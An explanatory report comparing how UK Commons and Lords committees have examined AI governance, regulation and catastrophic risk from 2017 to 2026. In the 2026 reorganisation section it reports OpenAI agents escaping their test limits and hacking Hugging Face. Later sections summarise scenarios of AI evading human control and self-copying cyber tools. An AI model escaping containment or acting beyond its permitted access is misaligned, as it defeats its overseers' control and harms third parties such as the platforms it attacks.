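# How the Commons science and technology committee and the House of Lords committees have treated AI

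## Which committees are being compared, and how do they relate?

Select committees are small groups of members of the UK Parliament who take evidence on a subject and publish recommendations to the government. The House of Commons, whose members (MPs) are elected, and the House of Lords, whose members (peers) are mostly appointed for life, each have their own. Committees in both Houses have investigated artificial intelligence (AI) since 2017. A temporary Lords committee reported on it in April 2018. The Commons science and technology committee published an interim report in August 2023 and a final one in May 2024. Between those two reports, in February 2024, the standing Lords committee on communications reported on large language models (LLMs), which are AI models trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language.

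### What a select committee can and cannot do

The modern Commons committees date from 1979, according to the Liaison Committee's *Purpose, policy, pounds and pressures* (2026). The Liaison Committee is made up of the chairs of all the other committees, and its *Core Tasks of Select Committees* describes the committees' job as scrutinising government policy, strategy, spending and public appointments. A committee picks a subject, asks for written evidence, questions witnesses in public and reports. It can send for people and papers, but it usually starts with an invitation. In September 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its letters inviting four AI developers to appear, in *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), and all four sent representatives three weeks later.

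Select committees cannot pass laws, give orders to companies or bind ministers. Ministers may reject every recommendation, but they are expected to reply, normally within two months. According to the dates in UK Parliament's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, the Commons committee published the government's reply to its interim report on AI after 11 weeks.

Most of the Commons committees shadow a government department and get their powers from the House's Standing Order No. 152. MPs elect the chairs, and Parliament publishes the counts from contested elections in *Results of Select Committee Chair elections*. The Lords fill their committees by agreement. Lord Ponsonby of Shulbrede, the Senior Deputy Speaker, explained the procedure in a written answer (UK Parliament, *House of Lords*, 2026). Party managers put names forward, a Committee of Selection proposes a membership, and the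 House agrees to it. Peers outside the main groups can apply directly to the Senior Deputy Speaker. The chair is chosen through the same process, without a ballot of the whole House.

For AI, how long a committee lasts matters more than how its chair is chosen. A temporary Lords committee answers one question and then disbands. The Lords reappoints its standing committees each session (roughly a parliamentary year), so they can return to a subject as the technology changes. A Commons departmental committee lasts as long as the Parliament, but its remit depends on the department it shadows, which a prime minister can abolish.

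### The inquiries and their evidence

The House of Lords appointed its Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence (the Lords AI Committee) on 29 June 2017 to examine the economic, ethical and social implications of advances in AI. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, chaired the 13-member committee, which included the sociologist Lord Giddens, the film producer Lord Puttnam and the Bishop of Oxford. The committee published its report, *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*, on 16 April 2018.

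The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence held a broad inquiry for its report *AI in the UK* (2018). It received 223 pieces of written evidence and heard 57 witnesses in 22 sessions between October and December 2017. Members also visited the AI company DeepMind, received a private briefing from the National Cyber Security Centre and took a lesson in programming a neural network. The committee asked how AI affects everyday life, what opportunities and risks it brings, how to engage the public and what ethical problems arise. Unless it stated otherwise, it used "AI" to mean "narrow" AI, systems that perform specific tasks. It took its working definition of AI from the government's industrial strategy of November 2017, which the business department produced while Greg Clark was Secretary of State. Clark later chaired the Commons science and technology committee.

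The Commons committee, chaired by Clark, a Conservative, launched its own inquiry on 20 October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The terms of reference covered AI's effects on society and the economy, whether and how to regulate it, and the government's proposals for doing so. The committee was then called the Science and Technology Committee, and became the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee after the government created a department of that name in 2023.

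ChatGPT changed the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's inquiry while it was under way. *The governance of artificial intelligence: interim report* (2023) explains that the committee decided to publish early because rapid development had made the debate about regulation "less theoretical, more significant, and more complex". The committee had ChatGPT write the first paragraph of the introduction and disclosed the prompt in the second. It had heard 24 witnesses by then, and it organised its findings as twelve "challenges" of AI governance, ranging from bias and privacy to a possible threat to human life.

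The committee then heard nine more witnesses and visited Boston, Washington and Brussels. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) returned to the same twelve challenges and offered a provisional answer to each. The committee agreed the text on 23 May 2024, the day after the prime minister called a general election, and addressed it to whoever would be in government afterwards. Six of the 11 members were Conservatives, four were Labour and one belonged to the Scottish National Party. Despite its Conservative majority of one, the committee had asked a Conservative government for an AI bill in 2023.

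The Lords Communications and Digital Committee (the Lords Communications Committee) began its inquiry on 7 July 2023, while the Commons inquiry was still running, and published *Large language models and generative AI* on 2 February 2024. Baroness Stowell of Beeston, a Conservative, chaired the committee. Its remit covers the media, digital matters and the creative industries, which helps explain why the report has a whole chapter on copyright.

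The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's inquiry, published as *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), had by far the narrowest scope. The committee chose LLMs as "a comparatively contained case study" and asked how they were likely to develop over the next three years. Members took evidence from 41 expert witnesses, reviewed more than 900 pages of written submissions, met small businesses and visited Google. Michael Wooldridge, a professor of computer science at Oxford, advised them.

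The table compares the four reports. HL and HC numbers are the serial numbers that the Lords and the Commons give their papers.

| Committee | Report | Chair | Start of inquiry | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lords AI Committee (temporary) | HL Paper 100, 16 April 2018 | Lord Clement-Jones | 29 June 2017 | 57 witnesses, 223 written submissions |
| Commons committee (departmental), interim report | HC 1769, 31 August 2023 | Greg Clark | 20 October 2022 | 24 witnesses, over 100 written submissions |
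| Lords Communications Committee (standing) | HL Paper 54, 2 February 2024 | Baroness Stowell | 7 July 2023 | 41 witnesses, over 900 pages of written evidence |
| Commons committee (departmental), final report | HC 38, 28 May 2024 | Greg Clark | 20 October 2022 | 33 witnesses in all, over 100 written submissions |

These differences limit any direct comparison. The 2018 Lords committee examined task-specific software across the whole of society, before anyone outside the field had used an LLM. The 2024 Lords committee examined one kind of model over a short, fixed period. The MPs set no such period and mainly examined the machinery of government and regulation.

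### How the committees used each other's work

The committees read one another's reports. The Lords AI Committee listed recent reports that it had tried to build on, starting with the Commons committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence*, published on 12 October 2016. In that report, the MPs thought it too soon for specific rules but wanted a standing commission to work out principles for AI.

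In its 2024 report, the Lords Communications Committee wrote that it wanted to build on the existing literature rather than repeat it. Its first footnote cites the 2018 Lords report, the Commons interim report and two government papers. Less than four months later, the Commons committee's final report cited the 2024 Lords report twice, in paragraph 169 on "black box" models, whose reasoning nobody can fully trace, and in paragraph 174 on open models, which anyone can download. For the interim report, the MPs had also used evidence that witnesses gave to another temporary Lords committee, on AI in weapon systems.

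Some of the same people were involved in both Lords inquiries. Wooldridge, the adviser in 2024, had sent written evidence to the 2018 committee, which relied on it when it said there had been "little to no progress" towards artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities. Baroness Harding of Winscombe also sent evidence in 2018 and was a member of the Lords Communications Committee by 2024.

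The committees borrowed from one another's work but did not work jointly. In describing how they ran their inquiries, none of the three mentions a joint session or an agreed division of subjects with the other House, even though two of the inquiries overlapped for almost seven months. Parliament can formally combine the Houses in a joint committee of MPs and peers. One of these, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, took up AI later and published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) on 14 September 2026. Its chair, the MP Alex Sobel, called for a single AI regulator in the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026).

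The Lords AI Committee had disbanded, so the Lords Liaison Committee, which is separate from the Commons body of the same name, checked what the government had done with the AI Committee's advice. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Committee* lists a letter from the Senior Deputy Speaker to the science minister, published in February 2020, and the minister's letter to him, published that September. A follow-up report, *AI in the UK: No Room for Complacency*, came out on 18 December 2020. According to UK Parliament's *No room for government complacency on artificial intelligence, says new Lords report* (2020), the report's main conclusions were that the government should coordinate its AI policy better and move on from deciding what the ethics of AI are to building them into real systems.

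The government replied in February 2021, but peers did not debate the follow-up until 25 May 2022, more than four years after the original report. Lord Clement-Jones opened the debate, which is recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI in the UK (Liaison Committee Report)* (2022). The motion asked peers to "take note" of the report and was not binding. Even so, the follow-up let the Lords return to a temporary committee's recommendations after the committee had disbanded.

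### The reorganisation of 2026

Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP and former shadow science minister, became chair of the Commons committee after the general election of July 2024. The committee scrutinised the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which Rishi Sunak had set up in 2023 to help make the UK what a plan quoted by the Institute for Government called "a global science and technology superpower by 2030". Andy Burnham announced the department's abolition soon after he became prime minister in July 2026.

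Its work was divided among three departments. Under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the Cabinet Office took over AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute (AISI). Science and innovation moved to an enlarged Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, and telecoms and online safety went to the culture department. AISI, which began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. It is not a regulator.

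Onwurah wrote to the three secretaries of state for details. *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (Markson, 2026) reported that she saw merit in spreading science and technology policy across government but feared "fragmented policy delivery", and that she had received assurances that her committee's work would continue. On 4 September she wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, after OpenAI agents escaped their test limits in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. In that letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough.

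On 13 September Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026) set out changes to standing orders that the Commons was due to agree the next day. Her committee would again be the Science and Technology Committee, and its official remit would shrink to the Government Office for Science, which supports the government's chief scientific adviser. Two days later its members questioned think tanks, scientists and start-up representatives about the department's abolition, in a session that Parliament lists as the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Machinery of government changes* (2026). On 15 October, now under its new name, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published more than 300 public suggestions for future inquiries in *What should MPs put under the microscope?* (2026), with AI among the main themes.

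The old name can cause confusion because the Lords also have a Science and Technology Committee. That committee produced neither the 2018 nor the 2024 Lords report on AI. Peter Kyle, then science secretary, made his first select committee appearance there, in *Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology (non-inquiry session)* (2024), when Baroness Brown of Cambridge was in the chair.

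The Lords Communications and Digital Committee has returned to one part of its 2024 inquiry. Under a new chair, Baroness Keeley, it published *AI, copyright and the creative industries* (2026) on 6 March. The committee heard 21 witnesses over seven sessions, according to PPC Land's *Lords demand AI firms disclose training data or face UK licensing freeze* (2026).

In the Commons, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, under the Labour MP Liam Byrne, has taken over the lead on AI safety. Before the reorganisation, as the Business and Trade Committee, it had studied AI at work, and it questioned ministers in July for *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). On 13 October it heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, then from the companies, then from AISI and senior officials. The next day it announced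 an inquiry into AI adoption, safety and governance (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). The inquiry will stay open as pieces of work finish, so that members can return to unanswered questions. Five weeks later the committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report on AI safety and security.

AISI and AI strategy now sit in the Cabinet Office, which neither Byrne's committee nor Onwurah's has a formal remit to scrutinise. Byrne's has the better claim to do so, since Narayan's post as AI minister spans the Cabinet Office and the business department.

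## Did the committees want new laws for AI?

In their four reports between 2018 and 2024, the committees never asked for a general AI law like the one the European Union agreed in December 2023. They accepted the UK's sector-based approach, under which existing regulators apply shared principles to AI in their own fields, and argued about how much legislation should support it. The peers opposed AI-specific rules in 2018, but by February 2024 they wanted compulsory safety tests for the riskiest models. The MPs moved the other way, asking for a bill in 2023 and, nine months later, asking only that the government be ready to write one.

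### The Lords in 2018: principles before law

Witnesses to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence disagreed about regulation. TechUK, which represented more than 950 companies, said that most worries about AI were about data, and that data protection law already dealt with them. The Foundation for Responsible Robotics wanted immediate action to stop algorithms from perpetuating injustice. Bristows, a law firm, thought regulation could help AI companies by building public trust, as it had for airlines. But few witnesses said clearly what the rules should be.

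The peers found the case against an AI-specific law more persuasive. Professor Chris Reed told them that no single regime could suit every AI system. Jerry Fishenden, a visiting professor at the University of Surrey, pointed out that companies could avoid a law on "AI" by dropping the label. The Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, warned that a new regulator might overlap with many others. The committee concluded that existing regulators should lead, with enough money and powers, and that two new government bodies should look for gaps in the law.

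In the meantime the committee proposed an ethical code for all sectors, which could become the basis of regulation later. The code would rest on five principles, set out in UK Parliament's *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords Committee* (2018):

- AI should serve the common good and benefit humanity.
- AI should be intelligible and fair.
- Nobody should use AI to diminish the data rights or privacy of individuals, families or communities.
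- All citizens have a right to an education that lets them flourish mentally, emotionally and economically alongside AI.
- Nobody should give AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings.

The peers also wanted the government to hold a global summit in London by the end of 2019 to agree international norms for AI. The UK hosted a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, but it focused on the safety of frontier models, not a common ethical framework.

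### The Commons in 2023: a short bill, quickly

The government set out principles for regulators in a white paper in March 2023, covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and redress. The principles had no legal force, but ministers expected to require regulators to have "due regard" to them later. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee thought this requirement was enough to justify a "tightly-focussed AI Bill" in the next King's Speech, the annual announcement of the government's planned laws.

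The MPs' argument was largely about timing. They expected the King's Speech of November 2023 to be the last before a general election, so if the government left an AI bill out of it, Parliament would probably pass no AI law until 2025 at the earliest. By then companies might have built their products around EU rules, and British rules would come too late to matter, even if they were better.

The proposal was modest. Its one definite element would have required regulators, not AI companies, to have "due regard" to the white paper's principles. This would have given the principles some legal weight, but it would not have let anyone inspect a model or delay its release.

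### The Lords in 2024: stronger regulators and compulsory tests

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee decided that LLMs did not yet need a major law of their own. The peers thought the technology was too new and the risk of accidentally stifling innovation was too high. Their inquiry did not cover wider AI legislation.

They had heard good arguments on both sides. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, said that developers should not get a "free pass", and that medicine and aviation showed that governments could regulate fast-moving technical fields. Rachel Coldicutt of Careful Industries, a research consultancy, said that a government may write poor rules if it moves fast, but may spend years trying to unpick established business models if it waits. She favoured stronger direction from government, with measures to prevent harm, and cited the progress of the Online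 Safety Act as a warning.

Without a new law, much depended on the regulators, so the committee wrote to ten of them. Ofcom, the communications regulator, had 60 data scientists and machine learning experts. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which could expect a growing number of bias cases, had no data scientists or specialists in AI governance. Several regulators lacked the expertise to audit an AI system or the power to get information from its developer. The white paper had promised central teams to support the regulators, but eight months later those who gave evidence did not seem to know what had happened to the teams. The department told the peers that the teams had 23 staff.

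The committee therefore recommended giving the main regulators standard powers to gather information about AI and audit it, backed by penalties that would deter serious wrongdoing. It also asked for a legal review of liability. Zoë Webster of BT had told the peers that her company might be held responsible for faults in a model without knowing what data the developer had used or how it had tested the model.

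The peers' strongest proposal was mandatory safety tests for high-risk, high-impact models. The AI Safety Institute would develop the criteria with industry, regulators and civil society, using a mix of measures that could change with the technology. Developers would share the results with the government. Ministers would have powers to enforce safety recommendations, suspend a release or have a model withdrawn if it posed a credible threat to the public.

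The plan's practical weakness was that a legal duty to test could have taken effect before anyone knew what should count as a pass. The government's chief scientific adviser told the committee that AI did not yet have tests comparable even to the first stage of a drug trial. The plan would also have needed legislation, so although the committee objected to an extensive law on LLMs, its recommendations implied a narrow one.

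### The Commons in 2024: legislate if the present system fails

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had asked for an AI bill, but by May 2024 there was no time left to get one. It instead told the next government to be ready to legislate if regulators' powers and companies' voluntary commitments failed to protect the public. Computer Weekly reported this under the headline *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*. The committee asked ministers to say what would trigger a decision to legislate, such as a model's performance or the computing power behind it. It also wanted a review every three months so that Parliament could check the government's readiness.

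Ministers had already agreed to carry out a "gap analysis" of regulators' powers, which the MPs had recommended in 2023. The MPs welcomed the analysis in their final report, but the election had left no time to give regulators any new powers it might show they needed. They wanted the next government to finish and publish it quickly. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, took the report to mean that the government's approach was unravelling, but the MPs' complaint was narrower than that.

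The MPs were blunter about funding, calling the £10 million that the government had announced in February 2024 to help regulators prepare for AI "clearly insufficient". Ofcom, for example, had to deal with AI while also implementing the Online Safety Act. The MPs suggested that a levy on the industry could supplement public funding. The Lords' survey of regulators supports the MPs' view, since a regulator with no AI specialists cannot make much use of new powers.

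### Two direct disagreements, and one agreement

The committees responded differently to opaque, or "black box", models. The 2018 House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence thought it unacceptable to use a system that could substantially affect someone's life unless it could give a full and satisfactory explanation of its decisions. This might mean delaying the use of deep neural networks, now the dominant kind of AI. The committee said regulators might have to prohibit opaque systems in "significant and sensitive areas of life and society" if companies did not make them more intelligible. It would also have let regulators require more transparent systems in safety-critical fields, even if they were less accurate.

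Six years later the MPs accepted that some models will remain unexplainable, and wanted people to test and verify what those models produce. Under the Lords' rule, a hospital could not use an opaque diagnostic tool for important decisions, however good its record. The MPs' approach would allow it if testing confirmed its results, which is closer to how doctors use drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands. But the peers were thinking of the patient or job applicant who wants to challenge one decision, and a good average record is little help to that person.

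The other disagreement was about AISI's access to models before their release. Leading developers had reportedly agreed to such access at Bletchley Park, and the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was concerned by suggestions that some were not providing it. For the time being, the MPs relied on public pressure, asking the next government to name any company that had refused and publish its reasons. The Lords had already called it "naïve" to rely on voluntary commitments from a few firms, and wanted testing to be a legal requirement.

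The Commons and Lords committees largely agreed on copyright. In 2024 the Lords committee wanted ministers to settle the dispute over training AI on protected work, by changing the law if necessary, and to let rightsholders check whether developers had used their work. The Commons committee expected a settlement to include licences for future use and payment for past infringement, and wanted the government to enforce one if voluntary talks failed. In its March 2026 report the Lords committee found no need to reform copyright itself. It saw the problem as widespread unlicensed use and limited transparency, according to *Communications and Digital Committee issues AI and copyright report* (2026) from SCL, a society for technology lawyers.

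### What governments replied and Parliament enacted

Theresa May's government replied to the 2018 report that June. It agreed that blanket AI regulation would be inappropriate but resisted the peers' demand for explanations. It argued that too much emphasis on transparency could deter the use of AI, and that deep learning could make transparency prohibitively difficult. This was close to the position the MPs reached in 2024.

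Rishi Sunak's government left the AI bill out of the King's Speech on 7 November 2023, before it had replied to the MPs. Its formal reply, nine days later, defended the decision not to rush into legislation. In May 2024 ministers gave the Lords much the same answer on LLMs. They expected binding requirements for the most capable models eventually, but wanted to understand the risks better first.

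Labour came to power two months later and made a firmer promise. In the King's Speech of July 2024 it said it would seek "appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models, and it repeated this intention in its January 2025 reply to the Commons committee. As Rijo (2026) pointed out in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, no such bill had appeared more than two years after the speech.

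Parliament has passed narrower laws that affect AI. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 created a legal framework for self-driving vehicles, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the limits on fully automated decisions about people. Neither act requires developers to test frontier models or to show them to AISI.

### September 2026: MPs and peers ask for a regulator

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of six MPs and six peers, abandoned the idea that existing regulators could manage AI together after receiving more than 70 written submissions and holding ten evidence sessions. Onwurah, the chair of the Commons science committee, sat in when members questioned Narayan in February 2026, according to the transcript of the joint committee's *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026).

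The committee mainly objects that the current system acts too late and on the wrong people. UK law mostly applies once somebody puts an AI system to use, and regulators cannot test or block a system before its release. Developers can pass liability on to their customers, who often have less money and know less about the risks. An employer that buys recruitment software may be liable for discrimination it could not have detected.

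The members therefore called for an AI bill that would place obligations on everyone in the supply chain, graded by risk. A shopping assistant would face light requirements, while a system with a high risk of harming human rights would need approval before anyone could supply or use it. One independent regulator would oversee the regime, issue codes of practice and punish breaches. Rijo reported that it could also take systems off the market.

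The committee would ban some uses of AI, including subliminal techniques and software that infers people's emotions. It would also ban very powerful systems, such as artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, that risk widespread and very serious harm, including through "the capacity to evade effective human control". None of the four earlier reports went that far. The scope of the ban would depend on who decides that a system carries such a risk and on what evidence. The members left the exact list of prohibitions to a public consultation.

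The proposals address one objection the Lords heard in 2018, that detailed laws go out of date before they take effect. The act would set out broad principles and leave the detail to codes of practice, which are easier to change. The committee was also less demanding than the 2018 peers about opaque systems in one respect. Organisations would have to disclose when they use AI that significantly affects people and explain what they use it for, which they can do even when nobody can explain how the model works.

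### November 2026: ten gaps in frontier AI safety

Byrne's committee approached the subject from the other end. Where the joint committee began with people whom AI might harm, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee began with the companies that build the most capable models. Seven of its 11 members belong to the governing Labour Party. In *Guardrails for growth* they argued that the public will not adopt AI without trusting it, and they identified ten gaps in the UK's arrangements:

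1. no agreed definitions of acceptable harm and risk
2. no legal power to obtain access to models
3. no independent verification of developers' safety claims
4. weak controls on training, containment and the use of models inside a company before release
5. no duty to produce safety evidence before release
6. no mandatory reporting of incidents
7. no power to restrict or halt deployment
8. weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse
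9. inadequate liability and redress
10. weak protection for whistleblowers

Lords committees had already addressed several of these. The safety tests that the Lords proposed in 2024 would have done much to close the gaps on access, safety evidence and the power to halt a release, and both earlier Lords committees had asked for a review of liability. Controlling models inside companies departs further from the earlier proposals. The peers had designed their tests around public release, but a developer can train a powerful model and use it on its own systems without releasing it.

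The committee thought a single AI act would not be enough. It proposed targeted rules for known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights with remedies, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. It wanted the government to explain how these would fit with existing law.

Some of the gaps will be hard to close. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing published a month earlier, described continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how to reduce them. That makes it difficult to define acceptable harm in law. Another obstacle, which the committee acknowledged, is that American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, beyond the reach of UK law. Parliament could set conditions for selling a model in Britain, but it would struggle to control what a company in California does with one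 internally. This helps explain why the committee included a convention alongside its domestic proposals and called for evidence on how the UK could secure one during its G20 presidency in 2027.

Legislation also poses a risk to AISI, which has relied on companies' cooperation and its ability to hire experts. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described it as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grew louder. Legal powers would secure the access that companies can now refuse, but they could make developers more guarded about sharing anything beyond the legal minimum. The committee said both the cooperation and the talent needed protecting.

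### The government's position at the end of 2026

Ministers have not ruled legislation in or out. In a written statement on 7 September, *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told MPs that the ability to understand, secure and control AI had to advance along with its capabilities. Byrne wrote to ask about the government's approach to regulation, and the minister, Narayan (2026), replied in a letter on 23 September that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Two weeks later, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

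The government's reply to the joint committee was due by 14 November, but the government had not published one three days later. On 30 November Burnham gave MPs his clearest statement so far. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), a transcript, records his four principles: human control at every level, transparency about risks and incidents, independent verification of developers' safety work, and AI for good. He suggested that the independent experts doing the verification could work inside the AI companies.

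Byrne told Burnham that his four principles echoed many of those in *Guardrails for growth*. The two sets do overlap on incident reporting and independent checks. But Burnham presented his principles as the start of an international conversation before the G20 presidency, and none of them commits his government to a bill. The government's formal reply to Byrne's committee is due in January 2027.

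## How did each report judge catastrophic and existential risk?

None of the four reports predicted a disaster, and only one tried to measure the danger. In 2018 the Lords AI Committee set superintelligence aside in a few sentences. The Commons committee briefly discussed threats to human life in each of its reports, but gave no estimate or date of its own. In February 2024 the Lords Communications Committee set a numerical threshold for catastrophe and made forecasts for three and ten years ahead. It also distinguished catastrophic risk, meaning harm on the scale of the worst national emergencies, from existential risk, meaning a threat to human life worldwide.

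### The Lords in 2018: mundane but pressing risks

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence thought that many of the hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality". Its members discussed superintelligent machines, which would far surpass human cognitive abilities, but concluded that the real risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing".

The committee had little evidence on the question. Its inquiry focused on narrow AI, which largely excluded machines that could outthink people. Professor John Naughton and the AI researcher Toby Walsh told the committee that popular depictions of AI drew attention to remote threats such as superintelligence and away from nearer ones. Members were also cautious because AI had been through several "winters", when researchers failed to deliver what they had promised, and they doubted that the latest excitement would last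 indefinitely.

In November 2017, members went to Cambridge and spoke to academics at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, who research the opportunities and risks of AI over the coming decades. But the report's summary makes no recommendation about general AI.

The peers wanted the government to act on three dangers: unclear legal liability, criminal misuse and autonomous weapons. They opened the report with an imagined ordinary day, in which a video seems to show an MP attacking her party leader and a scam email copies a partner's writing style. To support the email example, they cited 26 experts who had warned two months earlier that AI could automate personalised fraud. They wanted research funders to make applicants show they had considered how others might misuse their work. They also asked the Cabinet Office to cover AI in its cyber security strategy and to research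 how to protect datasets from sabotage. On weapons, they compared the UK's definitions of automated and autonomous systems with those of other countries.

### The Commons in 2023: the last of twelve challenges

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee listed the "Existential challenge" last. The MPs wrote that "Some people think that AI is a major threat to human life" and that, if this was possible, governance had to protect national security. They then quoted people on both sides.

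Ian Hogarth, an investor, chaired the government's Foundation Model Taskforce, a forerunner of AISI. He had written that "God-like AI" could "usher in the obsolescence or destruction of the human race", though he found it hard to predict when. Matt Clifford, who advised the government on AI, had said that the models he expected in two years could "kill many humans, not all humans". Clifford was describing a catastrophe that most people might survive, but the MPs presented his remark as support for Hogarth's warning.

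Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, and Richard Moulange, a Cambridge researcher, sent the committee a submission about security. They were concerned about new biological or chemical weapons, unintended escalation and damage to nuclear deterrence. All of these could happen while AI was still a tool used by people.

Michael Osborne, a professor of machine learning at Oxford, told the MPs that predictions of existential catastrophe could come true, although he considered the models of the time "very far from human-level intelligence". He saw the international controls on nuclear weapons as a template. His co-researcher Michael Cohen asked the committee to imagine a button on Mars labelled "geopolitical dominance" that would actually kill everyone. He argued that if every government knew what the button did, none would race to press it. The argument depends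 on governments agreeing about the danger, and the MPs acknowledged that such an agreement, backed by inspections, would be hard to reach.

On the other side, Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president of AI research, had complained that focusing on artificial general intelligence crowded out rational discussion of anything else. Will Douglas Heaven, an editor at *MIT Technology Review*, had suggested that if something sounds like bad science fiction, "maybe it is". The government's white paper had called existential risks "high impact but low probability".

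Much of this was published comment that the MPs had not tested as evidence. They quoted Hogarth and Clifford from newspapers, and Pineau and Heaven from a magazine's newsletters. They did not say who was right or offer a probability. They asked the government to address all twelve challenges and did not rank them.

Earlier in the report, however, the MPs had written that nobody should see AI as creating "sentient machines capable of self-improvement and independent decisions". They argued that AI is a tool that humans instruct, and that humans then use what it produces. This fairly described most AI products in 2023, but as a claim about the technology in general, it rules out Hogarth's scenario, which the report discusses 66 paragraphs later. It does not rule out the dangers that Whittlestone and Moulange described, which better fit the committee's emphasis on national security.

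### The Lords in 2024: a scale and two forecasts

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee found little consistency in how experts described the risks of LLMs, and warned that some organisations might have an interest in exaggerating them or playing them down. It judged severity using the five impact levels in the National Risk Register, the government's public assessment of the emergencies the UK could face.

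| Level | Economic cost | Deaths | Casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Millions of pounds | 1 to 8 | 1 to 17 |
| Limited | Tens of millions | 9 to 40 | 18 to 80 |
| Moderate | Hundreds of millions | 41 to 200 | 81 to 400 |
| Significant | Billions | 201 to 1,000 | 400 to 2,000 |
| Catastrophic | Tens of billions | Over 1,000 | Over 2,000 |

The committee expected LLMs to mainly make existing crimes easier and cheaper over the next three years. It examined cyber attacks, terrorism, synthetic child sexual abuse material and disinformation, and rated the likely effects as minor to moderate. Lyric Jain, who ran the counter-disinformation firm Logically, estimated that Russia's Internet Research Agency had spent at least $10 million on its campaign against the 2016 US election, and that a private individual could now generate comparable material for $1,000.

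The scale counts only deaths, casualties and money, so two of the committee's reasonable worst cases have no obvious place in the table. For disinformation, the worst case was a long dispute over whether a national election result was valid. For abuse material, it was a volume of images that overwhelmed the police.

The committee then described three plausible routes to a catastrophe:

- **Biological or chemical release.** A model could make an attack easier to carry out, though the attackers would still need some expertise, the materials and probably sophisticated facilities.
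- **Destructive cyber tools.** Future systems might attack computers with little human direction, and improve and copy themselves. Research suggested that no system could yet do this, but developers were making progress on the components.
- **Failure of critical infrastructure.** A model connected to power, water or security systems might fail suddenly, and engineers might struggle to fix something whose reasoning they could not trace.

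It concluded that catastrophic risks were "not likely within three years", but that it could not rule them out as new models appeared and open models spread. It based this conclusion on agreement across most of its evidence. Three of the five written submissions it cited came from Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, which build the models.

When the committee explained the threshold, it treated deaths and financial damage as alternatives, but the forecast in its conclusion referred to thousands of UK deaths "and" tens of billions of pounds in damage. A cyber attack that cost £20 billion and killed nobody would therefore be catastrophic according to the table, but it would not clearly prove the forecast wrong.

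### No agreed warning signs

The peers worried most that nobody would see a catastrophe coming. Dame Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, told them that experts understood the warning indicators for pandemics but had not spelled out any for the worst AI risks. OpenAI described the scientific measurement of such risks as "still nascent".

Two professors compared LLMs unfavourably with older technologies. John McDermid of the University of York said civil aviation designs its software so that engineers can find faults quickly, which he did not think was yet possible with LLMs. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, said the nuclear industry has to show how likely a sudden catastrophic failure is, which LLM developers could not do. He thought companies should have been designing safe systems instead of adding safeguards to finished ones.

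The committee called this an "intelligence blind spot", though it saw "no cause for panic". It asked AISI to publish, as an immediate priority, an assessment of the engineering pathways to catastrophe and the warning signs for each. It wanted AISI then to plan measures to reduce the risks and find ways to encourage developers to build systems that are safe by design. The lack of agreed indicators also weakens the committee's own forecast, because the peers could report what most witnesses expected but had no good way to check whether those witnesses were right.

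### Were fears of extinction "exaggerated"?

In the peers' basic scenario for existential risk, governments or companies build extremely intelligent AI into important systems to gain a political, economic or military advantage. Humans then lose control, either because they gradually hand over decisions to systems they no longer understand or because the AI pursues goals that conflict with human welfare. For a sense of scale, the committee cited estimates of 2–5 billion deaths from an uncontrolled nuclear exchange between superpowers and more than 7 billion from a biological extinction event.

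No existing system could cause anything like this, and the experts disagreed about whether future ones could. Phil Blunsom, chief scientist at the AI company Cohere, did not see a strong existential risk from LLMs. Russell said that LLMs were "not on the direct path" to superintelligence but were "a piece of the puzzle". They could not make and carry out long-term plans, which he thought an AI would need to do to overcome human resistance, but he could not say with any certainty that researchers would need more than 20 years to solve this. Some industry surveys gave a 10% chance of human-level intelligence by 2035.

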